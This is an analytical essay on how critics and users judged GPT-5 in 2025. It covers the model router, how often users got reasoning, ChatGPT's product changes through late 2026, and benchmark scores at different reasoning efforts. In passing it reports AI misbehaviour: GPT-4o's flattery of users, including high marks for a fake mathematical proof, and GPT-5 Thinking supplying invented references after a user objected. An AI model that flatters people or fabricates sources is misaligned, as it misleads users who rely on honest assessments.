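Marcus published his verdict on GPT-5 two days after the launch. Cal Newport, a professor at Georgetown University, gave his verdict in The New Yorker and summarised it on his own site in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* William Falcon of Lightning AI gave his to Sharon Goldman for Fortune's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025). Alex Wilkins wrote his verdict for New Scientist and later explained what he had based it on to the newsletter Obsolete, which reported his explanation in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

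Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick had access to GPT-5 before its public release. Willison posted his notes on launch day, and Mollick described his experience in *GPT-5: It Just Does Stuff*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing. Mowshowitz collected his own views and many other people's in *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

| Who | Judgment | What they had used | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
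| Marcus | Not a terrible model, but an incremental one | About an hour's use, version not stated | The leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Grok 4, a rival model from xAI |
| Newport | "Just fine", better for some uses and worse for others | No use of his own reported | The leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 |
| Falcon, in Goldman | Not noticeably better than GPT-4 | Not stated | Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 |
| Wilkins, in Obsolete | Better than GPT-4, but by a smaller margin than GPT-4 beat GPT-3 | Published benchmark scores | The leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
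| Willison | Very competent, but no dramatic leap | Two weeks' preview, mainly of the full-size reasoning model | Other current models |
| Mollick | "A big deal" | Early access, relying on GPT-5 Thinking | The fast models that most people knew |
| Mowshowitz | GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 pro are substantial upgrades, and the fast model is little better than GPT-4o | Each version judged separately, partly from other people's reports | o3, o3-pro and GPT-4o |

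The last three people in the table are the most favourable and the only ones who clearly had the reasoning model in mind. That supports only half of the hypothesis, because none of the four critics said they had used the fast model.

### People who changed their minds

The clearest evidence for the hypothesis comes from Mollick, because he gave the same task to different versions. He asked ChatGPT to write code that would draw an otter using a laptop on a plane. This is hard for a language model, which has to place every shape by coordinates without seeing the result. About two-thirds of the time, the router classified the request as easy and ChatGPT returned a drawing at once. On the other tries, the model thought for six or seven seconds and produced a much better picture. When Mollick encouraged it to think hard, it took at least thirty seconds and added drifting clouds and a steaming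 cup of coffee that he had not asked for. Somebody who tried the prompt once would probably have seen the worst of these drawings, with no reason to suspect that a better one was available.

Several users preferred GPT-5's writing when the model reasoned first. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that earlier reasoning models thought for a long time about mathematics and code but answered writing requests almost immediately. He said GPT-5 Thinking was the first that might think at length about a story, and that only this version had "the real writing improvements". The router did not always select it. Mowshowitz quotes Nikita Sokolsky, who was unimpressed by GPT-5's writing until he read Roon's advice, and Dominik Lukes, who found the default "too meh" and used GPT-5 Thinking for his harder creative tests. Ilya Abyzov, who set the reasoning effort himself, was disappointed at minimal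 effort but saw "substantially better prose & humor" when he let the model think.

These accounts show that the version mattered to some people's opinions, but not how often, since a user who tried GPT-5 Thinking and still found it dull had less reason to write about it. The early reviewers were also unusual because OpenAI gave them access and they had days or weeks to learn which version to choose, while most people formed an opinion in an evening. Mollick wrote that he takes no money from AI companies and does not show them his posts in advance, so bias is a smaller concern than how little the reviewers' experience resembled an ordinary user's.

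### Disappointed users of the reasoning model

Willison is a difficult case for the hypothesis. He liked GPT-5, used it every day for two weeks and never wanted to rerun a prompt on a different model, but he still said it did not feel like "a dramatic leap ahead from other LLMs" (large language models). It also made a simple mistake when he asked it to sort a table of prices, putting a cheaper model above a more expensive one, though it got the order right once he told it to sort with Python code. He had long experience of the right version, yet he agreed with the critics about the size of the step and differed from them mainly in how much he valued reliability.

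The mathematician Daniel Litt had been unimpressed by both GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 pro. A commenter under Newport's post, who had a doctorate in a small field, had relied on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o at work. After another reader promised a huge improvement, the commenter gave GPT-5 Thinking a puzzle from work. The answer was possibly better than GPT-4.1's would have been, but it contained "a lot of confident BS". When the commenter objected, the model apologised and supplied invented references, one of which cited the person who had posed the puzzle.

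On launch day a user who posts as Lisan al Gaib complained that GPT-5 was terrible even when set to Thinking. Roon replied that the router was broken and sending questions to the wrong place. That would explain a bad answer in the default mode, but selecting the reasoning model by hand should have bypassed the router. Either the fault also affected manual selection, though OpenAI never said so, or the reasoning model itself disappointed the user.

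Defenders sometimes assumed that a lukewarm result must have come from the default mode. The Financial Times reported tests in which GPT-5 consistently performed in the middle of the field, and quoted Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton University, who praised its speed and low cost. Mowshowitz replied that these comments were about the version ordinary users got, with the router. But researchers who test a model on many tasks normally use the API, which had no router and served the reasoning model, so Kapoor's team had probably tested the version that Mowshowitz wanted critics to test.

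### Critics who did not rely on their own use

The hypothesis is weakest against critics who did not base their case on an answer they had received. Newport described no session with GPT-5 and argued instead from the fading gains from larger pretraining runs. Companies had turned to post-training, which he compared to souping up a car rather than building a more powerful one. He expected it to give better products but no more large leaps. On National Public Radio, according to Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR's All Things Considered*, he said that GPT-5 was great technology but not the transformative kind that people "had been promised ever since GPT-4". A better answer from GPT-5 Thinking would not rebut his argument about training.

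Marcus used GPT-5 himself for an hour, and it did fairly well. It answered several of his first questions correctly and "only fell apart altogether" when he asked for images, which a separate generator drew. Most of his evidence came from other people. Mathieu Acher, whom he trusts on chess, found that GPT-5 still struggled to follow the rules of the game, and a professor at Tufts University sent him a conversation in which it lost track of a simple chess problem. Marcus gave most weight to a study in which Arizona State University researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning breaks down on problems unlike those in the training data. If they are right, the finding counts against the reasoning model in particular, so telling Marcus to switch to GPT-5 Thinking would not have answered his criticism.

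Some people judged GPT-5 before using it. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the mood on X as "mostly disappointment" at first glance, before its author had access. In Washington, the AI policy advocate Dave Kasten, who did not think GPT-5 had failed, wrote that many people "who barely use AI" were asking what would happen now that it was a failure.

The router could still have influenced these people indirectly. Marcus cited complaints and screenshots from Reddit and elsewhere, Newport cited Marcus and a YouTube reviewer, and Goldman also cited Marcus. A reader of all three articles might have counted several independent verdicts, when much of the evidence came from the same weekend of complaints. Some of those complaints were about the fast model, so the router is a plausible cause of the general mood, though it doesn't explain Marcus's and Newport's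 arguments well.

### GPT-4, o3 or the next great leap

People disagreed about GPT-5 more because they compared it with different earlier models than because they used different versions of it. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier, and Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-5 was "a pretty big advance over GPT-4, but it happened in stages". Daniel Eth, another commentator he quoted, thought the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as large as the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but that o3 had already delivered most of the improvement. A subscriber who had used o3 all summer would therefore have noticed little change, whichever GPT-5 model answered.

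People also remembered GPT-4 as better than it had been. When Peter Gostev compared the oldest version he could get with current models, he struggled to find any interesting task that the old version could do. It refused to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and none of the code it wrote worked.

Obsolete's main reply to reports that AI progress had stalled was that journalists were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. When asked which tests showed a smaller leap, Wilkins named MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On MMLU, the score rose from 44% for GPT-3 to 86% for GPT-4, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. GPT-4's scores left no room on either test for another gain of the same size.

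A measure without a ceiling avoids that problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long programming tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. The length doubled about every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about every six months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so progress on this measure had not slowed. Obsolete saw a possible slight slowdown because the length grew about 27-fold in the second period, compared with about 33-fold in the first, but the second period was also shorter, at 29 months rather than 34.

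Critics reasonably questioned whether such figures showed that the models had become more useful. Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies say that 2025's models were a lot more useful to them than 2024's, despite the better scores. METR's measure covers programming, and Obsolete acknowledged other METR research in which code that passed automated tests still needed a lot of work before it could be used. A person who used ChatGPT for letters and recipes could notice no improvement in them, despite METR's two-hour result for programming.

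Several friendly reviewers accepted that the step was small. The newsletter Understanding AI said GPT-5 was not the dramatic breakthrough people had expected from the name. Wildeford called it incremental on benchmarks and "a 'meh' in vibes for experts". Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argued that releases had become so frequent that each one looked minor, even though the overall trend was still very positive. A columnist in Oman Observer's *How GPT-5 surprised me* (2025) agreed that GPT-5 only nudged the frontier forward, but still felt "filled with wonder and nerves". These writers disagreed with the critics more about what a small step meant than about its size.

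### GPT-4o, the colder tone, the charts and the promises

The angriest complaints in the first days were mostly about losing older models, not about GPT-5's intelligence. Accounts that received GPT-5 immediately lost GPT-4o, o3 and six other models, with no notice period. Willison (2025) read the ChatGPT forum on Reddit for *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* and found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint. One user there acknowledged that GPT-5 might be stronger at reasoning and coding, but relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes another user's post, which had 10,000 upvotes, saying that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

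Altman gave in at about noon Pacific time on 8 August, the day after the launch, and promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August every paying user had it in their menu, along with a setting that restored o3 and GPT-4.1. Only Pro users got GPT-4.5 back, because it was expensive to run. Altman conceded in a post that removing, without warning, models people depended on "was a mistake". Newport reported that a petition for GPT-4o had more than 4,000 signatures within days. That is about one in 175,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, although few people who miss a product sign a petition for it. The signatories wanted a particular model's manner, so no change to the router would have satisfied them.

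Mowshowitz attributed much of the early hostility on Reddit to GPT-5 being less warm and encouraging than GPT-4o, whose manner was partly the flattery that OpenAI had set out to reduce. Wyatt Walls tested the change by asking several chatbots, with their thinking modes off, to mark a fake proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, out of ten. He repeated the request five times. GPT-4o gave the proof 6.5 on average and GPT-5 gave it 4.7, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 0. GPT-5 was less flattering than GPT-4o but still much too generous, so it could annoy both the users who missed GPT-4o and those who wanted an honest opinion.

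The launch presentation gave sceptics more to criticise. Altman apologised for misdrawn charts, and Walls pointed out that another chart, about deceptive behaviour, contained a wrong figure that should apparently have been about 17. The engineer Horace He noticed that the first demonstration, on how wings produce lift, repeated the common error that air passing over a wing must meet up again with the air that passed underneath. In a game on the launch page, the player could jump in mid-air without limit. The chart errors reflect on the staff who prepared them. The faulty demonstrations are weak evidence about the model, though slightly stronger than a random screenshot, because OpenAI had chosen them to show GPT-5 at its best.

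Altman had also raised expectations. Before the livestream he posted a still from a Star Wars film showing the Death Star, a space station that can destroy planets, and almost six million people viewed it. In January he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence. KSL's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* reported on launch day that he called GPT-5 a "significant step along our path to AGI". Opponents agreed that the hype had hurt GPT-5's reception. Marcus thought people might have accepted another incremental update if Altman had not kept "hinting at the moon", and Mowshowitz blamed most of the disappointment on hype and the number in the name. The commentator Teortaxes called GPT-5 Thinking the best model for most tasks and said he was mainly upset about the decision to call it GPT-5.

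### Judging the product that people received

In their best reply, the critics accept that GPT-5 Thinking was good but argue that GPT-5 should be judged by its default mode. They treat the results of an expert who knows which setting to pick as the exception. OpenAI had sold GPT-5 as a single system that would choose the right amount of thought, and it had removed the old menu so that people would not have to choose. A user who trusted that promise and got a poor answer had used the product correctly. Telling them they should have selected a different version blames them for not making a choice that OpenAI had said they no longer needed to make.

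Supporters of the model supplied much of the evidence for this. Mowshowitz judged the automatic mode "a poor product unless you are on the free tier" and concluded that subscribers still had to choose a model by hand every time. Mollick trusted the smaller GPT-5 models much less than GPT-5 Thinking. Anand Chowdhary, co-founder of a sales software company, told Goldman that the router "feels like magic" when it works and "feels broken" when it does not. Platformer argued that users have no reason to trust a company to pick a model for them when it saves money by picking the cheapest, so companies should give users control or at least show which model is answering.

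This is persuasive as a judgment of ChatGPT in August 2025, though it does not always lead to an unfavourable verdict. Mollick expected the router to help most people, since many had never switched from GPT-4o and would now see a reasoning model for the first time. The reply also supports a claim about one company's product, whereas Newport and Marcus had drawn conclusions about what the technology could do. The strongest available version is the right one to examine for that purpose.

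### The verdicts in late 2026

Newport had asked whether AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while", but it soon improved. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, published in September 2026, Willison (2026) dated the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. With these models, coding agents, which write, run and correct code by themselves, went from often making mistakes to being "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis". Two months later, in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), he counted that as the first of three turning points within a year. Another came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a public version of a model that Anthropic had at first considered too dangerous to release. In October 2026, Mollick published *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*.

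Willison and Mollick had both liked GPT-5, so neither is a neutral witness. Willison's testimony is more useful because he had refused to call GPT-5 a leap but described a turning point three months later. His examples come mostly from programming. Progress in ordinary conversation may have been slower, as Altman predicted in August 2025 when he told reporters that chatbots would not get much better even though the models behind them were improving rapidly. But Newport's forecast was about AI in general, so a change in one large and valuable kind of work is enough to count against it.

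The models of 2026 cannot settle whether the critics misread GPT-5 itself. The judgment that it was no great leap over the models released shortly before it still looks right. Willison and Mowshowitz both shared it at the time, although Mowshowitz also called GPT-5 Thinking a substantial upgrade over o3. Falcon's judgment that GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4 was already doubtful in August 2025, given METR's figures and Gostev's failed search for something the old model could do. The critics were wrong to treat a small step as a sign that the next steps would not matter. Willison describes Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as incremental improvements too, but with them coding agents became reliable enough for daily work.

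## How often people used reasoning, and how ChatGPT changed afterwards

Some reviewers named the GPT-5 model they had used, but most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users never wrote a review. OpenAI could see which models its users were getting, and within five weeks of the launch its chief executive and its finance chief had each given a figure for how much people were using reasoning.

### How many people got any reasoning

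On 10 August 2025, three days after the launch, Altman posted that the share of users who used reasoning models each day was rising significantly. It had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), who copied the post to his blog, thought the figures showed how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

These are shares of people, not messages, so someone who got reasoning on one of twenty messages counts as much as someone who used it for every message. On an average day that weekend, 93% of free users and 76% of Plus subscribers got no answer from a reasoning model, but the share who did get one had grown at least sevenfold among free users and more than tripled among Plus subscribers.

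The share of messages was probably much smaller, at least on the free plan, where OpenAI allowed one message a day to the full reasoning model. If 100 free users each sent eight messages in a day and seven of those users used that allowance, the reasoning model would have written seven of the 800 answers, or under 1%.

The share of people who used reasoning at least once in a week would have been larger than the daily share, unless the same people used it every day. If everyone used ChatGPT daily and the same 7% of free users got reasoning each time, the weekly share would also be 7%. If each free user instead had a separate 7% chance every day, it would be about 40%. For Plus subscribers, the same two assumptions give 24% and 85%. Among people who judged GPT-5 after a single evening, the share who had used reasoning was probably closer to the daily figure.

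Altman's numbers are the best evidence that the router affected opinions of GPT-5. A free user who was unimpressed that weekend had most likely judged the fast model or its mini version. On a given day before the launch, 93% of Plus subscribers used neither o3 nor o4-mini, so the complaint that GPT-5 was barely better than o3 came from a minority even of paying users. Most of the others would have compared it with GPT-4o.

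It is unclear whether the router caused the whole increase. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* credits the router, but the sentence that Willison quoted gives no cause. The router is the obvious explanation for free users, because almost none of them had used the "Think" button available to them before August. But Plus subscribers could also select GPT-5 Thinking manually, and that weekend the model was new, their limits had doubled and the menu displayed it more prominently. Some of the rise from 7% to 24% probably came from curiosity, which would have faded.

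### The finance chief's figure

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke at Goldman Sachs's Communacopia conference on 9 September 2025 (Yahoo Finance, *OpenAI CFO*, 2025). *Top OpenAI exec dishes at a Goldman Sachs conference*, a summary in the news digest Briefly, reports that about 7% of GPT-5 use was "reasoning workloads", up from about 2% before the launch. It attributes the increase to the new model picker technology (the router).

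This 7% is unrelated to Altman's 7% of free users, because it is a share of workloads, not people. The summary doesn't define a workload, which could be a message, a token or an amount of computation, and the result depends heavily on which it is. Suppose a direct answer is 100 tokens long and a reasoning answer adds a 3,000-token chain of thought. If 7% of messages went to the reasoning model, those messages would account for about 70% of all the tokens that GPT-5 wrote. If 7% of tokens came from reasoning answers, only about one message in 400 would have involved reasoning.

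Friar's figure is easier to reconcile with Altman's if it counts messages, because Altman's numbers for free users imply about one reasoning answer in 115 under the assumptions above. But if 7% of all messages used reasoning, either paying customers used it heavily or its use had grown a lot since August. Under either reading of Friar's figure, at least 93% of GPT-5's answers in September did not use reasoning.

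Businesses that bought access by the token behaved differently from consumers. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens grew roughly 320-fold, and that nearly 200 organisations had each processed more than a trillion tokens of all kinds. A multiple that large implies a tiny starting point, and a few very heavy users can pull up an average, but developers who set the reasoning effort themselves and paid for every token were buying far more than before. The low consumer figures therefore don't show that reasoning was of little use. Many ChatGPT messages are simple, and people with hard questions did not always know that a better answer was available.

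### From August to November 2025

OpenAI first changed the menu on 12 August, letting paying users choose Auto, which left the decision to the router; Fast, which always used the fast model; or Thinking, which always used the reasoning model. OpenAI still expected most people to want Auto. The Decoder commented that complexity can only be shifted, not eliminated, and that users had to compensate when the router failed.

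On 17 September OpenAI gave paying users control over how long GPT-5 Thinking spent reasoning, explaining that some users found it too slow. Standard became the default, and the old default for Plus became an option called Extended. Pro subscribers also got Light, for the quickest answers, and Heavy, for the longest thinking. Plus subscribers who used the model on the web and left their settings alone therefore got less reasoning after the change, although the model's name stayed the same.

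The router also began switching models for reasons other than difficulty. In late September, users of GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered them with a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety system. When a conversation became sensitive or emotional, the system could override the user's choice of model for a single message, sending it to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. ChatGPT would say which model was active only if the user asked.

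On 3 October, OpenAI updated its fast model, by then called GPT-5 Instant, and reported that it handled signs of distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. The router would now send messages showing distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model, so that people got help more quickly.

In GPT-5.1, released on 12 November, Auto still chose between the fast model and the reasoning model, but the fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, could now do a little reasoning on tougher questions. People could therefore no longer tell from a model's name how much reasoning had gone into an answer.

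### Why OpenAI removed the router for free users

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for Free and Go users. It announced this in a short note at the end of the GPT-5.2 entry in its release notes. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select Thinking from a menu in the message box. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

OpenAI gave two explanations for removing the router. In the release note, it said it wanted "to maximize choice". This is hard to accept, because free users could already select Thinking, so the change removed an option and added none. To offer more choice, OpenAI could have kept the router and let people switch it off, as it did for subscribers the following March. OpenAI gave a better reason to WIRED, as relayed by The Decoder, saying feedback showed that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.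 This explanation at least addresses what users wanted, though OpenAI published no data to support it.

Speed is the explanation with the most support. According to The Decoder, a person familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. This is a secondhand report from one unnamed source, and it gives no numbers. But OpenAI's public statements are consistent with it. The company shortened the default thinking time in September, and that of GPT-5.2 in January, because users complained about waiting. Those changes affected people who had chosen the reasoning model. Free users whom the router had sent to it without asking were presumably less patient.

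In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements on the Free and Go plans in the United States, which also gave it more reason to care how often free users came back. No source connects the two decisions, but a company that plans to earn money from advertising would notice if slow answers drove users away.

The evidence that OpenAI made the change to save money is indirect. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* gives that motive in its headline, but Gizmodo had received no reply from OpenAI when it published the article. Token counts make the motive plausible. In the example of a hundred free users and 800 messages, direct answers of 100 tokens each would come to 80,000 tokens. Seven chains of thought would add another 21,000, so reasoning on fewer than one answer in a hundred would have raised the number of tokens written by about a quarter. OpenAI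 also kept the router for the customers who paid most, which fits the cost explanation. It fits the speed explanation too, since people who pay for a better model may also be more willing to wait for it.

Speed and cost are compatible motives, since long chains of thought make answers both slower and more expensive to produce. The evidence supports speed as a real motive but doesn't show how much cost mattered. It also doesn't show that the router was choosing badly, because people can leave to avoid waiting even when the slower answer is better, and those who leave before it arrives can't judge it. OpenAI told WIRED that it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved.

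Gizmodo and The Decoder both regretted the loss of the safety routing. OpenAI had already stopped sending safety-routed conversations to reasoning models two months earlier, when it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead. In December, OpenAI defended itself by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on the company's safety tests.

### From a router to a scale of effort

On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking thought on its Standard and Light settings, and by mistake reduced Extended as well. It cut Standard again slightly on 3 February and restored Extended the next day, after more than three weeks in which subscribers who chose that setting got less thinking than it had previously provided. Anyone who used these settings in ChatGPT to compare GPT-5.2 with a rival during those weeks was testing a weaker configuration than December's under the same name. OpenAI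 cautioned that thinking times are not comparable between models either, because it tunes each one separately.

On 13 February OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT. Developers could still use GPT-5 through the API, but nobody could repeat the August 2025 tests in ChatGPT, the product most people had been judging.

The router then gradually became less visible to subscribers too. On 17 March OpenAI reduced the menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro, and moved the router into a settings panel as an option called "Auto-switch to Thinking". It stayed on for people whose last chat had used Auto. From 18 March, Free and Go users who selected Thinking got a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. In April OpenAI added "Fast answers", which gave ready-made answers to common factual questions unless the user turned it off.

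On 10 June OpenAI renamed the options for Plus and Pro subscribers. Standard thinking became Medium, Extended became High, Heavy became Extra High, and Light disappeared. The menu was now a scale of reasoning effort with Instant at the bottom, much like the setting developers had used for GPT-5 from the start. Users could choose whether Instant switched to Medium when a question seemed to need it.

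On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers worldwide. It gave no reason. Automatic switching had lasted about four months for free users and thirteen for subscribers. ChatGPT could still switch models for safety, but that was not the routing OpenAI had advertised with GPT-5. ChatGPT also still had a model picker, which Altman had promised in February 2025 to remove.

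The table lists what answered a message when the user had not asked for reasoning.

| From | Free and Go | Plus |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, with the router choosing | GPT-5, with the router choosing |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2, with the router choosing |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant or a reasoning model, with the router choosing |
| 17 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant, with escalation as a setting |
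| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, with escalation as a setting |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol, with escalation as a setting |
| 14 September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |

Go began on 18 August 2025, and changes usually took several days to reach everyone.

The August 2026 update again gave free users an arrangement much like the one they had before GPT-5, with unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna and a "Think" button for harder questions. The button costs OpenAI little if free users choose reasoning as rarely as they did in early 2025, when under 1% of them used a reasoning model on a given day.

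GPT-6, released in October, can begin its reply while it is still thinking or using tools and add findings as they arrive, so people have something to read sooner. If slow answers drove free users away in 2025, this addresses the cause more directly than a router that tries to limit how many they get. The GPT-6 name still covers several models. Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, other plans get GPT-6 Sol, and the Pro reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra. In late November, according to *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026), OpenAI began replacing GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats with a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for conversation.

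### Why the default still matters

Two people who tried "GPT-5" in August 2025 might have received different models because the router sorted their messages differently, while two people who try "GPT-6" in late 2026 may receive different models because one of them pays. The newer difference is easier to discover, since anyone can look up what a plan includes, but harder to get around. In 2025 a free user's question could reach the full reasoning model by luck or by including the phrase "think hard". For GPT-6, OpenAI lists only Luna for Free and Go users in the chat tab, however they phrase the question.

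Most people keep ChatGPT's default setting. Fewer than 1% of free users used reasoning on a given day when they had to press a button for it, and 7% did when OpenAI made it automatic. In June 2026 OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant its most-used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no usage percentages when it ended automatic switching, in December or in September, so the share of people who now choose reasoning themselves is unknown. Unless habits have changed a great deal, that share is small on the free plan.

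Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, wrote in an April 2026 post copied by Thread Reader that many people had tried the free tier of ChatGPT at some point the previous year and let it inform their views "a little too much". He contrasted viral videos of ChatGPT's voice mode fumbling the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash with OpenAI's best paid coding model, which he said could work coherently for an hour by itself. Willison (2026) added that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than people assumed. When he asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date after which it had learned nothing new, it gave April 2024.

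Karpathy was describing what he saw on social media, not a survey, and he added that even a $200 subscription did not close the whole gap, because the gains also depended on what people used the models for. OpenAI has since improved the voice mode he complained about. It replaced the underlying model in July 2026, and from September voice mode could use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions, within the limits of each plan. The fast models have also improved, and since GPT-5.1 some of them reason a little without being asked. A free user's impression of AI in late 2026 is therefore better founded than it was in August 2025, though it is still based on the model that OpenAI can afford to give everyone.

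## Benchmark scores for the same model with more and less reasoning

When ChatGPT answered without reasoning in August 2025, its answers were worse on some questions and about as good on others. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions marked in a set way, show how large the difference could be. The best way to measure it is an effort sweep, which runs one model on the same questions at several reasoning-effort settings.

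### How an effort sweep works

A tester runs the model on the same questions at each effort setting, with the same prompts, tools and marking, and counts the tokens it writes. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. If it solves 14 of 30 problems at one setting and 28 at another, the difference must come from the amount of thinking or from luck, not from better training. A comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5's reasoning model is harder to interpret because OpenAI changed both the training and the amount of thinking.

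Scores on short tests depend partly on luck. On a 30-question test, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points, so a small gap between neighbouring reasoning settings may disappear if the tester repeats the run.

A sweep across reasoning effort settings measures how much additional reasoning helps a model that reinforcement learning has already trained to reason. The gap between the lowest and highest settings may overstate the value of reasoning, because a model trained to answer immediately might do better than a reasoning model limited to little reasoning. The gap may also understate that value, because the lowest setting still allows some reasoning. OpenAI describes minimal effort as a way to get faster answers "without extensive reasoning first", which doesn't rule out brief reasoning.

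### OpenAI's scores with and without thinking

For some of its launch tests, OpenAI charted GPT-5's score both with and without thinking. Vellum's *GPT-5 Benchmarks*, a blog post by a company that sells tools for building on language models, relays several of the figures. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for the model to fix, thinking added 22.1 percentage points. GPT-5 scored 74.9% with thinking, so it scored about 52.8% without. OpenAI ran 477 of these problems, so GPT-5 solved roughly 105 more of them with thinking.

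According to OpenAI, GPT-5 with thinking scored 94.6% without tools on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam. Vellum describes a rise from 71.0% to 99.6% without Python tools, but the 99.6% probably came from a run in which GPT-5 could write and execute code. If the 71.0% is a score without tools, thinking added 23.6 points and cut the share of wrong answers from 29% to about 5%.

GPT-5 pro scored less than three points higher than the reasoning model on GPQA, a benchmark of science questions. Moving from the reasoning model to GPT-5 pro is similar to adding one more level at the top of the reasoning effort scale.

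Thinking raised GPT-5's coding and mathematics scores by much more than the leads over other models that launch coverage reported. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, GPT-5 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified by 74.9% to 74.5%, a margin of about two problems. It beat o3 on AIME by 94.6% to 88.9%, with both at high effort. Without thinking, GPT-5 would have trailed each model by about 20 points on the same benchmark.

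The charts are weaker evidence than a test of one model at several effort levels, because OpenAI's methods note does not identify which model answered without thinking. If it was ChatGPT's fast model, the charts compare two models with different training, and thinking accounts for only part of the gap. GPT-5's score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified also depended on more than effort. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems, and counting the other 23 as failures would lower the score to about 71.5%. OpenAI also cautions that verbosity, the setting for answer length, can change results. The 74.9% came from the default verbosity, while some tests in the system card used a higher verbosity than developers could select.

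### The upper bound and the typical answer

The launch scores came from high reasoning effort, and OpenAI described them as an upper bound. An upper bound is reasonable to publish as a measure of what a model can do, but it is a poor guide to the answer a particular person will get, and the headline claims omitted this qualification. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 was comparable to or better than experts in about half the cases on an internal test covering more than 40 occupations, but only "when using reasoning".

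If the router had sent half of a set of AIME problems to the reasoning model, and the fast model had scored the 71.0% in OpenAI's chart on the rest, ChatGPT's average would have been about 83%, well below the advertised 94.6%. The true average could have been higher, because competition problems look difficult and the router may have sent most of them to the reasoning model. It could also have been lower if the reasoning model used less than high effort, but OpenAI did not disclose the effort level used in ChatGPT at launch.

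Ordinary messages rarely resemble AIME problems, and few of them reached the reasoning model. By the most generous reading of the finance chief's September figure, 93% of GPT-5's answers involved no reasoning. Most people who read the launch scores and then tried ChatGPT were therefore comparing one model's published scores with another model's answers.

### The sweep by Artificial Analysis

OpenAI gave Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, access to GPT-5 before launch. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) reports the model's scores at all four effort settings on the company's Intelligence Index, which at the time combined eight tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming, following instructions and reasoning across long documents.

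| Reasoning effort | Index score | Gain over the setting below | Nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 44 | | Close to GPT-4.1 |
| Low | 64 | 20 | Between DeepSeek R1 and o3 |
| Medium | 67 | 3 | Close to o3 |
| High | 68 | 1 | Above every other model |

With the same weights, GPT-5 ranged, depending on reasoning effort, from the best model on the index to about the level of GPT-4.1, a fast model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. It used 82 million tokens to finish the tests at high effort, about 23 times the 3.5 million it used at minimal effort.

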